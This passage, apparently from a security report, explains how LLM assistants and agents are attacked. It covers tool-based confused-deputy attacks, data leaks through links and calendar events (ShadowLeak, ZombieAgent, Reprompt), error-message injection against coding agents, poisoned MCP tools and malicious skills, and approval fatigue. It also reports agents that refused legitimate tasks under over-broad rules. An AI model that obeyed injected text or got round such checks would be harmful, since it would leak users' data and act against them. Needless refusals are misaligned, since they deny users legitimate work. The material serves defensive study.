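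Kasabji also suggests giving doubtful memories an expiry date. If unconfirmed notes expired after two weeks, the one about the bookkeeper would have been gone before Ruth sent her quote. But the note would still have affected any quote she sent within those two weeks, and Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim uses the system.

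## How do tools and displayed output turn text into actions?

An injected instruction can reach the context window through email, search or memory, but it is still only text, and so is the model's response. The harm comes when other software acts on that response by running a function, executing a command or displaying a link.

### From text to a function call

Marlow's assistant can send mail because its developer wrote a function for the purpose and put a description of it in the context window. The description gives the function's name, its arguments and what it does:

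`send_mail(to, subject, body, attachment): sends an email from the firm's account`

The model's training included examples of tool use, so it can write a call in the expected format when a function suits the task. If Ruth asks it to send the price list to the accountant, part of its output might be:

`{"tool": "send_mail", "to": "[accountant's address]", "attachment": "price-list.pdf"}`

The application parses this text into the function's name and arguments. It can reject a call to a function that doesn't exist, or one with a missing or malformed address. If the call passes, the application runs the function with a credential, such as an access token, that the firm supplied when it set up the assistant. The credential doesn't need to appear in the model's input.

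Checks on format can't establish who wanted the email sent. The function's result then goes back into the context window, so an outsider's email can influence the next call. (Tool descriptions are input too, and a later section covers malicious ones.)

### How the assistant becomes a confused deputy

The supplier can't open Marlow's shared folder or send mail from its account. He can still get the price list if the assistant uses its own authority for him, which would make it a confused deputy:

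1. The supplier emails the firm about delivery dates and adds a request for the price list.
2. Ruth asks the assistant to answer his question about delivery dates. The assistant calls the inbox tool, and the mail server returns his email because the assistant may read the inbox.
3. The model treats the request for the price list as part of its task and outputs a call to open the file. The file server allows this because the assistant may read the shared folder.
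4. The model outputs a call to send the file to the supplier. The mail server allows this because the assistant may send mail.

Both servers applied their rules correctly. They checked the assistant's credential, which was valid, but the calls didn't show that the idea of sending the price list came from the supplier. Ruth could have caused the same calls by asking the assistant to send him the file.

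The firm could give the assistant the permissions of whoever is using it, instead of running it from one account for everybody. An apprentice could then no longer use it to open the payroll. But when Ruth asked the assistant to read the supplier's email, the assistant could still use her permissions to follow instructions he had put in it.

### Excessive agency

How much whoever supplies the text can gain depends on how much authority the assistant has. OWASP's "excessive agency" category covers assistants with too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

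An assistant has excessive functions if it can do things its job never requires. Marlow's developer might install a ready-made mail package so the assistant can read and send messages, and the package might also let it create forwarding rules. Nobody at the firm would ask for a forwarding rule, but an injected instruction could make the assistant create one that sends a stranger a copy of every future email.

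Permissions are excessive when the assistant needs a function but its credential allows more access than that function requires. For example, an assistant that looks up delivery dates may only need to read one folder. If its credential lets it read and change every shared file, the same lookup function can also open the payroll.

Excessive autonomy means the assistant can take a consequential step without anyone checking it. Suppose the developer has removed the forwarding function and limited outgoing mail to existing contacts. The supplier is an existing contact, so the assistant could still send him the price list. If Ruth had to approve attachments, she might notice the price list before it was sent.

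OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so a sensible company uses software to limit how much the worker can refund. The limit applies whether a customer has fooled a person or a model. The article recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and build those.

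### Output that becomes a query, a command or a web page

Even an application with few tools can be unsafe if other software acts on the model's text without checking it. Suppose Marlow lets staff ask questions about orders, and the model turns each question into an SQL command. Natanzi and Tang list SQL injection in cases like this as an LLM vulnerability. Parameterised queries don't prevent it, because they protect commands that a programmer wrote in advance, and here the model writes the whole command. An injected instruction could make the model write a command that deletes the orders, and the database would not treat it as an error because it is valid SQL.

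The developer could write the command in advance and let the model supply only the surname, which would restore the protection but limit staff to the questions he had thought of. Or he could keep the flexible version and connect it through a database account that can only read orders. This would prevent the model from deleting an order, though it might still reveal one to the wrong person.

Coding assistants often turn output into shell commands, which the operating system runs directly. In January 2026, The Hacker News described a critical flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor trusted certain commands built into the shell, so an injected instruction could use them to change settings that other programs rely on, without the user seeing the change. A harmless-looking command that the user approved afterwards could then run the attacker's code.

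A web browser also treats some text as code. If the assistant's chat page inserts an answer unprocessed, a script in the answer could run in Ruth's browser and act within her logged-in session. Developers can reliably prevent this by escaping the answer, which converts special characters so that the browser displays them instead of interpreting them. However, most chat products are designed to display links and images, which can leak data without any script.

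### How a link can carry data out

When a browser loads a web address, it sends the whole address, including any data added at the end, to the site's server, which commonly records it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can use this to steal private information. The attacker injects an instruction that gets the model to write an address on the attacker's site with the private information at the end, then reads that information in the server's records.

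The user has to click an ordinary link before the browser loads its address, but the browser loads an image's address automatically to display the picture. Marlow's assistant could therefore leak the oak prices even if the developer had removed its permission to send mail.

Chat apps can create the same problem when they fetch links to show previews. The security company PromptArmor points out that data can leave as soon as an agent posts its answer in an app such as Slack or Telegram. Willison (2024) notes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that an agent's developer can prevent this in Slack by turning off previews for the agent's messages.

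The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023 and recounts its history in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a browser rule that generally stopped images from loading. OpenAI began checking addresses that December, but Rehberger found ways around the check and places where OpenAI had not applied it, including the iPhone and Mac apps.

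OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites an inadequate defence. Many legitimate sites have addresses that redirect visitors, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. A very strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026, researchers at Miggo Security disclosed a way to leak private data through Google's Gemini assistant without a link or an outgoing message. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, which caused it to read the invitation. Gemini then created a new event containing a summary of the victim's private meetings and gave the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar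 settings, the attacker could read the new event.

Gemini treated an outsider's description as part of the user's request and put private information in an event without regard to who could see it. The calendar's permissions kept the attacker from opening the private meetings, but they didn't stop Gemini from copying the contents somewhere he could read them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the instructions got past defences against malicious prompts because they looked plausible by themselves and became dangerous only when Gemini could act on them. Google confirmed the flaw and has since mitigated it.

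The security company Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News, warns that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may become a way for data to leak. At Marlow, that would include a delivery schedule the firm shares with its supplier. Someone who counted only the tools that can send messages would have missed this risk.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. In *ShadowLeak*, researchers at the security company Radware made it leak information from a connected Gmail account. They sent an email containing instructions that a person might not see, such as white text on a white background. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message and opened a URL that contained them. The user saw no sign of this, and the user's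 employer couldn't have detected it on its own network because the request came from OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI already restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT would load images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the agent's browsing tool. The tool could therefore open an address even if ChatGPT would not load an image from it.

The model at first refused a direct request to send personal data to an outside address, as well as several disguised requests. After more attempts, Radware's researchers found an approach that they said worked 100% of the time in repeated tests. OpenAI later published an attack email with the same wording and reported a 50% success rate. The two companies may have tested different versions of the agent or of the full email. OpenAI also says that most attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT send secrets to a third party fail because safety training leads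 the agent to refuse. Radware's early failures support this, although OpenAI can only count the attempts it has noticed.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, so the agent could no longer add an employee's name to the end of an address.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that an agent could leak private data without breaking the new rule, which relied on the assumption that an unaltered address couldn't reveal anything private. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for a different character, and the agent spelled out the data by opening them one after another without changing any of them.

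ZombieAgent also bypassed a restriction on memory. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using memory after using a connected service such as Gmail in the same chat, but still allowed the reverse order. Instructions in a shared file could therefore plant a memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email before each later answer. Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December.

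After the second fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link was in a known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat, according to Infobae's *El ataque ZombieAgent comprometería la privacidad en ChatGPT pese a nuevas medidas* (2026). OpenAI builds its index with a crawler that has no access to users' conversations, so an address in the index is unlikely to contain data from a particular user's mailbox. If a link meets neither condition, the agent has to try a different site or show the user a warning.

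Pascal Geenens, a vice-president at Radware, calls such guardrails quick fixes for specific attacks in Tom's Hardware Italia's *ShadowLeak evolve e supera le difese di ChatGPT*. That seems fair for the first restriction. The second covers more, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email or disguises the data. But an attacker can still have pages in the index, and the agent's choice between them can reveal something. If there are N pages to choose from, each choice can convey up to

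log₂ N bits

A choice between two pages leaks one bit, enough to reveal whether Marlow plans to cut jobs, and with 1,024 pages each visit leaks 10 bits. Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would slow the leak but not stop it. Restrictions in other products have had gaps too. Willison had been impressed by the protection against leaks in a tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages, but he reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the tool's design.

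### Coding agents that read other people's text

A coding agent can read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Much of what it reads comes from a repository, the shared store of a project's code and documents. In a public project, strangers can often report problems or propose changes, so they can put instructions where the agent will find them.

Attackers can also plant harmful instructions in error messages. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied software projects in which different people control different parts. They built a small to-do list application in four programming languages and asked an agent to repair a failing test. The attacker controlled only the backend, the service that stores the to-do items. When the agent ran the test, the backend returned an error that presented a harmful action as a step in the repair.

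There were ten such actions, including sending out a fake password key, deleting the agent's history and installing an untrusted package. The researchers tried each one 15 times for every combination of five models and the four languages, for a total of 3,000 trials. The agent completed the attacker's action in 2,845 of them, or 94.8%. The backend was authorized to report its own errors, but not to change files on the developer's computer. As with the supplier's email, the agent used the developer's authority for someone who didn't have it.

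This result does not apply to repository text in general. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues put the same text in three places and made sure the agent read it each time. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of 45 trials in which the agent completed the attacker's action.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
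| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Live error response | 93.3% | 97.8% |

An agent has to act on error messages to finish its work, which may explain much of the difference. But the text was also written as an error message, so it would have looked out of place in a document. Text written for a document might work better there than the text in the first row did.

The main test used a research agent with no limit on steps and no human approval. Fu and colleagues also tried the attacks on two commercial products in their default settings, which still let the agents complete the harmful actions without approval. The attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% on Anthropic's Claude Code. All attempts to change file permissions or add an access key failed on both products. But these attacks succeeded in 33% to 47% of trials when the researchers replaced the explicit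 commands with vaguer descriptions of the same actions, so at least some of the earlier failures had depended on wording. The application was tiny and the models were smaller or older than the best available by October 2026, so the rates may not hold for a large company's current systems.

Instructions in the system prompt either failed to stop most attacks or prevented the agents from completing many legitimate tasks. When the prompt contained only a general warning about unsafe error messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still carried out the attacker's action in 94.7% of trials, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 66.0%. A detailed list of forbidden actions cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate tasks. For example, neither model would add an access key that the project's own build system needed, because the list banned adding any keys.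 The developer needed a rule that depended on whose key it was and who had asked for it.

### Running up the bill

An attacker can also make an agent waste money without stealing or changing anything. Natanzi and Tang mention floods of requests, very long inputs and expensive tool loops, and call the financial version of these attacks "denial-of-wallet".

One of the ten attacks in *CARI* used an error message to make the agent loop. The message contained instructions to rebuild some files, run the test again, and expect failure until the hundredth attempt. A normal repair used about 6,000 tokens on average, while a successful attack used about 12 million, roughly 2,000 times as many. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, one failed test would cost $12 instead of less than a cent.

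The cost can grow faster than the number of attempts because the application usually sends the earlier text back to the model each time. If the context window starts with c tokens and each round adds a more, the model reads this many over n rounds:

cn + a · n(n + 1) / 2

Doubling n doubles the first term and nearly quadruples the second. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 50 to 100, token use grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.4, depending on the model.

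A long input increases c. If an outsider sent Marlow a 100,000-token attachment and the assistant needed 20 more model runs to finish its task, the model would process 2 million attachment tokens, unless the application removed the attachment or the provider reused earlier computation.

Loops are easier to control than most of the other attacks, because repetition is a clear sign of one. The detailed list of forbidden actions stopped every attempt to start a loop, and both models still completed all the legitimate rebuilds. Ordinary software can also count the rounds and stop the agent after 20, although a developer with a difficult bug would sometimes have to raise the limit.

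## What risks do outside components bring in?

Marlow's developer wrote the assistant's `send_mail` function himself, but he took most of the other parts from people he has never met. If the firm runs an open model on its own server, the assistant may depend on all of these components:

| Component | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Holds the weights | Opening it runs hidden code |
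| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights that change a model's behaviour | It weakens refusals in a model the firm has already tested |
| Tokeniser files | Convert text to tokens; often include the template that joins messages | An altered template adds instructions or runs code |
| Framework | Connects the model to documents and tools | It executes the model's text as a command |
| Inference server | Loads the model and runs it on request | A malformed request crashes it or gives an attacker control |
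| Package | Supplies ready-made code for common jobs | It runs an attacker's code with the application's permissions |
| Tool server | Offers tools in a standard format | Its descriptions give the model orders |
| Agent skill | Gives an agent written instructions, sometimes with scripts | It directs the agent to install malware or send data out |

These components depend on other components. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, studied 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and programs. They listed the packages each application required, then the packages those required, and so on. Nearly half of these chains were seven packages deep, and the longest was 15. Developers also create models by fine-tuning other models, and 90.1% of the 109,211 models in the study trace back to 161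 models.

Forty-nine percent of the applications depended on at least one package with a known vulnerability. About 70% of those applications could have reduced the risk by installing newer versions. However, an attacker can't always reach the flaw, because the application may never use the faulty part of the package. Many of the applications were also obscure (about 2,500 had 50 likes or fewer), so the 49% figure may not hold for well-maintained commercial products.

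### Model files that run code

A model file is mostly a long list of numbers, so opening one sounds harmless. But many developers have saved models with pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. A step can call a function, so a tampered file can run a command when Marlow's developer loads it, before the model has received any text. (A backdoor from poisoned training data acts only when the model runs.)

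*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes flaws of this kind in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library. Lollms, another program, downloaded a chat template along with a model and processed it in a way that could run an attacker's code.

Newer formats such as safetensors store numbers and labels without any steps to execute, but the code that reads the file can still have errors. *Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu) found that malicious model files could exploit such errors in llama.cpp and vLLM, two popular programs for running models locally. The results ranged from a crash to running an attacker's code. Marlow should load unfamiliar models on a machine that has no access to its mail or shared folder.

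### Flaws in the surrounding software

Most reported flaws in LLM software are familiar programming mistakes. Wang and colleagues collected 529 vulnerabilities reported in 75 projects between January 2023 and October 2024 and sorted them by cause. The largest group, 45.7%, came from poor control over resources such as files, memory and network connections. More than half of these were path traversal flaws, where a file name leads outside the intended folder. Another 25.1% came from passing on untrusted text without making it safe, but only 28 of the 529 involved unchecked model output.

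These proportions partly reflect where people looked. A site that pays for reports of AI vulnerabilities supplied two-thirds of the candidates, and four projects account for a third of the final set.

Fixes were available for 300 of the vulnerabilities (56.7%). Wang and colleagues judged 24 of those fixes ineffective, and those 24 led to 34 further vulnerabilities. In one case, the LlamaIndex framework executed Python code written by a model. Its developers added a check that rejected code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in names. Like a filter for known attack phrases, the check caught only the patterns it listed, and someone later got past it with code that avoided them.

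Gomez-Rangel and colleagues compared 50 security advisories from popular applications and from the software that runs models locally.

| | Applications | Local inference software |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 21 | 29 |
| Most common flaw | Making the server fetch an address the attacker chooses (6) | Crashing or overloading the program (10) |
| Second most common | Planting scripts in the application's web pages (5) | Running the attacker's code (7) |
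| Median time to fix | 41 days | 398.5 days |
| Average time to fix | 234 days | 504 days |

The time to fix runs from the release of the first vulnerable version to the release of the corrected one, so it includes time when nobody knew about the flaw. When an advisory didn't say which version introduced a flaw, the researchers assumed it had been there since the project began. They did this for 14 of the fixed flaws in inference software and five in applications, which probably exaggerates the difference in fix times between the two. But a flaw in inference software can affect many products, since 54 of the 89 popular applications they examined could run models locally.

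### Invented and hijacked packages

Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names in a public package index, upload malicious code under it and wait for someone to follow the recommendation.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of those names appeared in all ten repetitions. An attacker can therefore find names for malicious packages by asking a model the questions that developers are likely to ask.

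The study measured invented package names, not successful attacks, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Checking that a package exists gives little protection, because it will exist once an attacker has registered the name. Restricting a coding agent to an approved list of packages would avoid the problem, but developers would have to approve each new package.

An attacker can also plant malicious instructions in software that people already trust. Amazon Q is a coding assistant that developers can add to the editor VS Code. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes how someone hijacked it through a malicious change submitted on GitHub. The change contained instructions for the assistant to wipe the user's files and Amazon cloud resources. Amazon included the change in an official release in July 2025. The company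 said a syntax error had kept it from running, and issued a corrected version.

### Tool descriptions that give orders

The Amazon Q attacker wrote an instruction for an agent to carry out. A tool's description can also contain such an instruction, because the model has to read the description to know what the tool does.

Many applications now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, on the user's computer or over the internet. When Marlow's assistant connects to one, the server supplies the tool descriptions that the application adds to the context window.

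Suppose Marlow adds a delivery company's parcel tracker. Its code looks up parcels correctly, but its description contains an instruction for the model to put Marlow's price list in the "notes" argument of every request. When Ruth asks about a parcel, the assistant sends the list to whoever runs the server. Someone who inspected only the tracker's code would find nothing wrong. Security researchers call this kind of attack tool poisoning.

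AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* describes MCPTox, an August 2025 test with 1,312 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers. Of the 20 agents tested, one running OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, and attacks on it succeeded 72.8% of the time. More capable models tended to be more susceptible, perhaps because they followed instructions better. All of these models are now old, and the test measured how agents responded to malicious tool descriptions, not how common such descriptions are in practice.

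### Malicious servers in circulation

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for poisoned tool descriptions in the official public registry of MCP servers. He obtained source code for 14,353 servers in August 2026 and searched it for patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. The scanner found no tool poisoning, which would put the true rate below about 0.03%. But it recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Counting only those raises the upper limit to about 0.09%, and the search could still have missed poisoned descriptions with disguised wording.

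More mundane weaknesses were common. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers for accepting network connections without proper checks. Kraishan inspected 42 of these findings by hand and judged 30 of them correct, so he estimated the true share as

(1,373 / 14,353) × (30 / 42) ≈ 6.8%

For command injection, where outside text can end up in a command, only 7 of 42 findings were correct, which lowered the estimate from 1.06% to 0.18%. These estimates depend on one person's judgement, but they show how much a scanner can overcount vulnerabilities when no one checks its findings.

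*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a much higher rate of tool poisoning, in 47 of the 414 running servers that its researchers audited in July 2026, or about 11%. They found servers through package registries, internet scans and several other sources, so their sample differs from Kraishan's. They may also have counted descriptions that his narrower patterns would not have matched.

Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers it flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when someone installed or loaded them. Among flagged agent skills, 26% contained one of these attacks, and none ran code on installation or loading. These percentages cover only components that Ox had already flagged, so they don't measure how common suspicious components are. They don't contradict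 Kraishan's very low rate, since 22% of a small number of flagged servers could be a tiny share of all servers. Ox sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in demand for this kind of screening.

### Servers that change after approval

A server can become malicious after people have come to trust it. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. The addresses of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host. He thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an application using the server can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so it can't show when one has changed.

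An attacker may be able to impersonate an MCP server without breaking in, by buying its lapsed domain. Ox analysed 5,095 host names from MCP registries and found that over 2% no longer led anywhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Some of these were for sale. Carlini and colleagues had similarly used lapsed domains to show how someone could poison image datasets.

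Users can't rely on popularity to find safer servers. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of weaknesses. OX Security reports that 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious test server without review.

People also disagree about who should fix problems in MCP itself. In April 2026, Ox claimed that a design choice in Anthropic's official MCP software could let attackers run commands on as many as 200,000 servers (ITPro, *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*). Anthropic called this expected behaviour, which left developers to protect their own projects. In an opinion piece, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, argues that a major revision of the protocol in July 2026 moved still more of the security work to developers.

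### Agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for a kind of task, often with helper scripts. A skill for preparing quotes might explain Marlow's pricing rules and include a small program to add up the timber. The agent reads the instructions when it needs them and can run the scripts with the user's permissions.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the text and code for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and watched what it did. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of those collected. One of these, called "email", secretly copied every message to an attacker.

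The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. More than half came from one attacker, who imitated well-known brands. The true number is probably higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 93.2% had triggers the tests hadn't activated.

Of the malicious elements in the confirmed skills, 84.2% were in the written instructions and 8.5% were in executable code. A scanner that checks only code would miss most of these elements. But the attacks were often conventional, and the most common element was downloading and running a script from elsewhere.

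*MalSkillBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in 703 malicious skills from another source. In 86.3% of them, a harmless-looking task required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. This helps explain Ox's finding that none of the skills it flagged ran code during installation. The agent can install ordinary malware itself when a skill's instructions list it as a requirement for the task.

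A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a study by Nöther and colleagues in which most of 473 popular skills would execute a malicious action in at least one configuration. Someone using Marlow's quoting skill might need it to read the price list, and an attacker could then exploit that access with an injected instruction.

### What signing, pinning and inventories can do

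Software developers already have ways to manage components from strangers. A digital signature lets Marlow's developer check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed. This would catch a model file that someone altered on its way to the firm, but not a file that its original author made malicious, or a bad change that the real publisher had accepted and signed, as could have happened with Amazon Q.

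Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component, ideally with a hash of its contents, so that a new release can't be installed unnoticed. Help Net Security reports that some applications instead fetch the latest version of an MCP server every time the agent loads it. Skills are usually static files that users update by hand, which makes silent changes less likely. But pinning gives no protection if the chosen version is already malicious. Ox found that 82% of malicious MCP servers were malicious in the first version it saw. Pinning also keeps known flaws in place, so the developer still has to review and apply updates.

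A component inventory lists everything an application uses, so the developer can quickly check whether a newly reported flaw affects it. Ma and colleagues could identify packages fairly easily from the files that list an application's requirements. But only 2,008 of the 3,859 applications named the models they used, and only 308 directly mentioned a dataset. For many LLM applications, an inventory would therefore omit the parts that most affect what the model does. It also wouldn't reveal a malicious tool description unless someone read it.

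Scanners can check descriptions and skills, but they miss many malicious ones. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, a scanner from the security company Snyk caught only 28.7% of the malicious samples. A stricter scanner would block some useful skills, because instructions that look malicious can be legitimate in a security-testing tool, as *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) points out.

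Remote tool servers are the hardest case, because Marlow never receives the code. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publishers' own infrastructure, where an outsider can't verify what is running. Kraishan recommends that applications remember a server's host and warn the user if it changes. Marlow's developer could similarly save the tool description he approved and block the tool if the server sends a different one. He can't do this for the tool's results, since a parcel tracker has to return new information each time, and any of it could contain an instruction.

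## What part do users and operators play?

Even if Marlow's developer checks every outside component, users still decide what to type into the assistant, which links to open and which actions to approve. The operator, who sets up and runs the application, decides what it can access and what it records. At Marlow, Ruth and the developer share that job.

### Users who test the rules

A user who can only send requests and read the answers can still attack the application. Besides jailbreaks, Natanzi and Tang list prompt leakage and resource exhaustion among the attacks available to such a user.

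Suppose Marlow adds a chat assistant to its website to negotiate quotes. The system prompt contains an instruction to be polite, the lowest price the firm will accept for a door, and the password to the orders database. If a customer gets the model to reveal the prompt, the damage depends on what is in it. The instruction to be polite is useless to him, but if he learned the lowest price, he would know exactly what to offer, and with the password he might get into the database without using the assistant.

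Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat a system prompt as configuration that users may recover, not as secure storage. Marlow's developer can keep the password in the code that looks up orders and never send it to the model. He could also keep the lowest price in code that tells the model only whether an offer is high enough. A patient customer could still find that price by making repeated offers. Seven yes-or-no answers would identify it among 128 possible whole-pound prices, so the code should also cap the number of offers.

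### Secrets that users supply

Honest users put sensitive information into the application too. A user might paste in a complaint that includes a customer's address and card number, and ask for a draft reply. Depending on the product, copies may end up in the chat history, memory and the provider's logs. Natanzi and Tang point out that each of these places needs its own protection. For example, deleting the conversation may not delete the logged copy.

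The Hacker News reports that Dor Yardeni, director of security research at Varonis, advises people not to share anything in a chat that someone could use for ransom or extortion. That advice is hard to follow in an office that handles customers' details all day. Marlow can at least choose a product that lets it control which copies are kept and for how long.

### One click on a genuine link

A user can also become a victim by doing something that looks safe. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, that was disclosed in January 2026. Copilot accepted a prompt as part of a web address and ran it when the page opened. The "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier rely on the same kind of feature. An attacker could put instructions in a link to Microsoft's real website, and Copilot would run them in the session of anyone who clicked.

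Copilot had a safeguard against leaking private data through web requests, but it covered only the first request, so a repeated request got past it. Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each one on the previous answer. In its demonstration, Varonis used these instructions to request the user's location and a summary of their last conversation. The leak could continue after the user closed the chat. Someone who inspected the link would have seen only the opening instructions, not those the server sent later.

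Checking the link's domain would not have helped, because the domain was genuine. After Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw in August 2026, the United Nations University (UNU) advised people to read a prompt before it runs when possible, but users had no time to do this with Reprompt. UNU also suggests disconnecting apps that the assistant doesn't need. This generally limits what an attacker can reach, although Reprompt worked without any connected apps.

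Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published it, and business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. But in June, Varonis reported a similar attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which can read whatever its user can read at work. Varonis recommends that developers treat text from a link as untrusted throughout a session, including in repeated and follow-up requests. An application could also wait for the user to press a button before running the text, but it would have to verify that the user pressed it.

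### A click the user never made

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude act in the user's browser. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted instructions from any script running on the claude.ai website, including scripts from other extensions. Anthropic responded by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments.

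In July, Manifold Security showed that another extension could still start these tasks, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Claude for Chrome started a task when it detected a click on a particular button, but it didn't check the browser's label for whether the click came from a person or a script. Another extension with access to claude.ai could therefore create the button and forge the click. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic's earlier fix had changed which requests could be made without restricting who could make them.

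By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity in the first case and 9.6 in the second. The attack worked only if a malicious extension was already installed, which is a serious problem in itself. But that extension didn't need permission to open Gmail, because it could use Claude's.

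Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May and suggested a one-line fix that would reject clicks made by scripts. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July, confirmed that the check was still missing, and found no patch as of 14 July.

An application must verify who made a request before using its authority to carry it out. A click on an approval button doesn't prove that the user approved the request. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes a test in which a script sent commands to Claude's desktop agent and clicked the approval buttons itself, and argues that a logged-in web session isn't evidence of the user's consent either. Researchers showed with Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat that attackers can also forge the text of an approval request, so that the user approves something other than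 what they think. Marlow could send approval requests to a separate app on Ruth's phone and have ordinary code write them from the actual function call.

### How often people approve

Even when an approval request is accurate and the right person answers it, that person may not have read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, where people asked to approve many actions stop paying close attention. It reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure for August at 97%.

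A careful reviewer will approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall. They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

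Anthropic also ran the commands through a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block an action. The table shows how many commands each caught.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, the testers would have stopped only six that the classifier missed. However, the testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. People might also read more carefully if the classifier left them fewer requests to review.

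A rough calculation shows why frequent requests lose their value. Suppose Marlow's assistant asks Ruth for approval 50 times a day, and a careful reading takes 20 seconds. Over 20 working days, she would spend

50 × 20 × 20 = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

If a person reviews 1,000 requests a month and only one is dangerous, she would soon learn that approving them without reading almost never causes trouble.

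Some users turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a script may give only the script's name, not what it will do to the user's files.

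### Whether a person in the loop is enough

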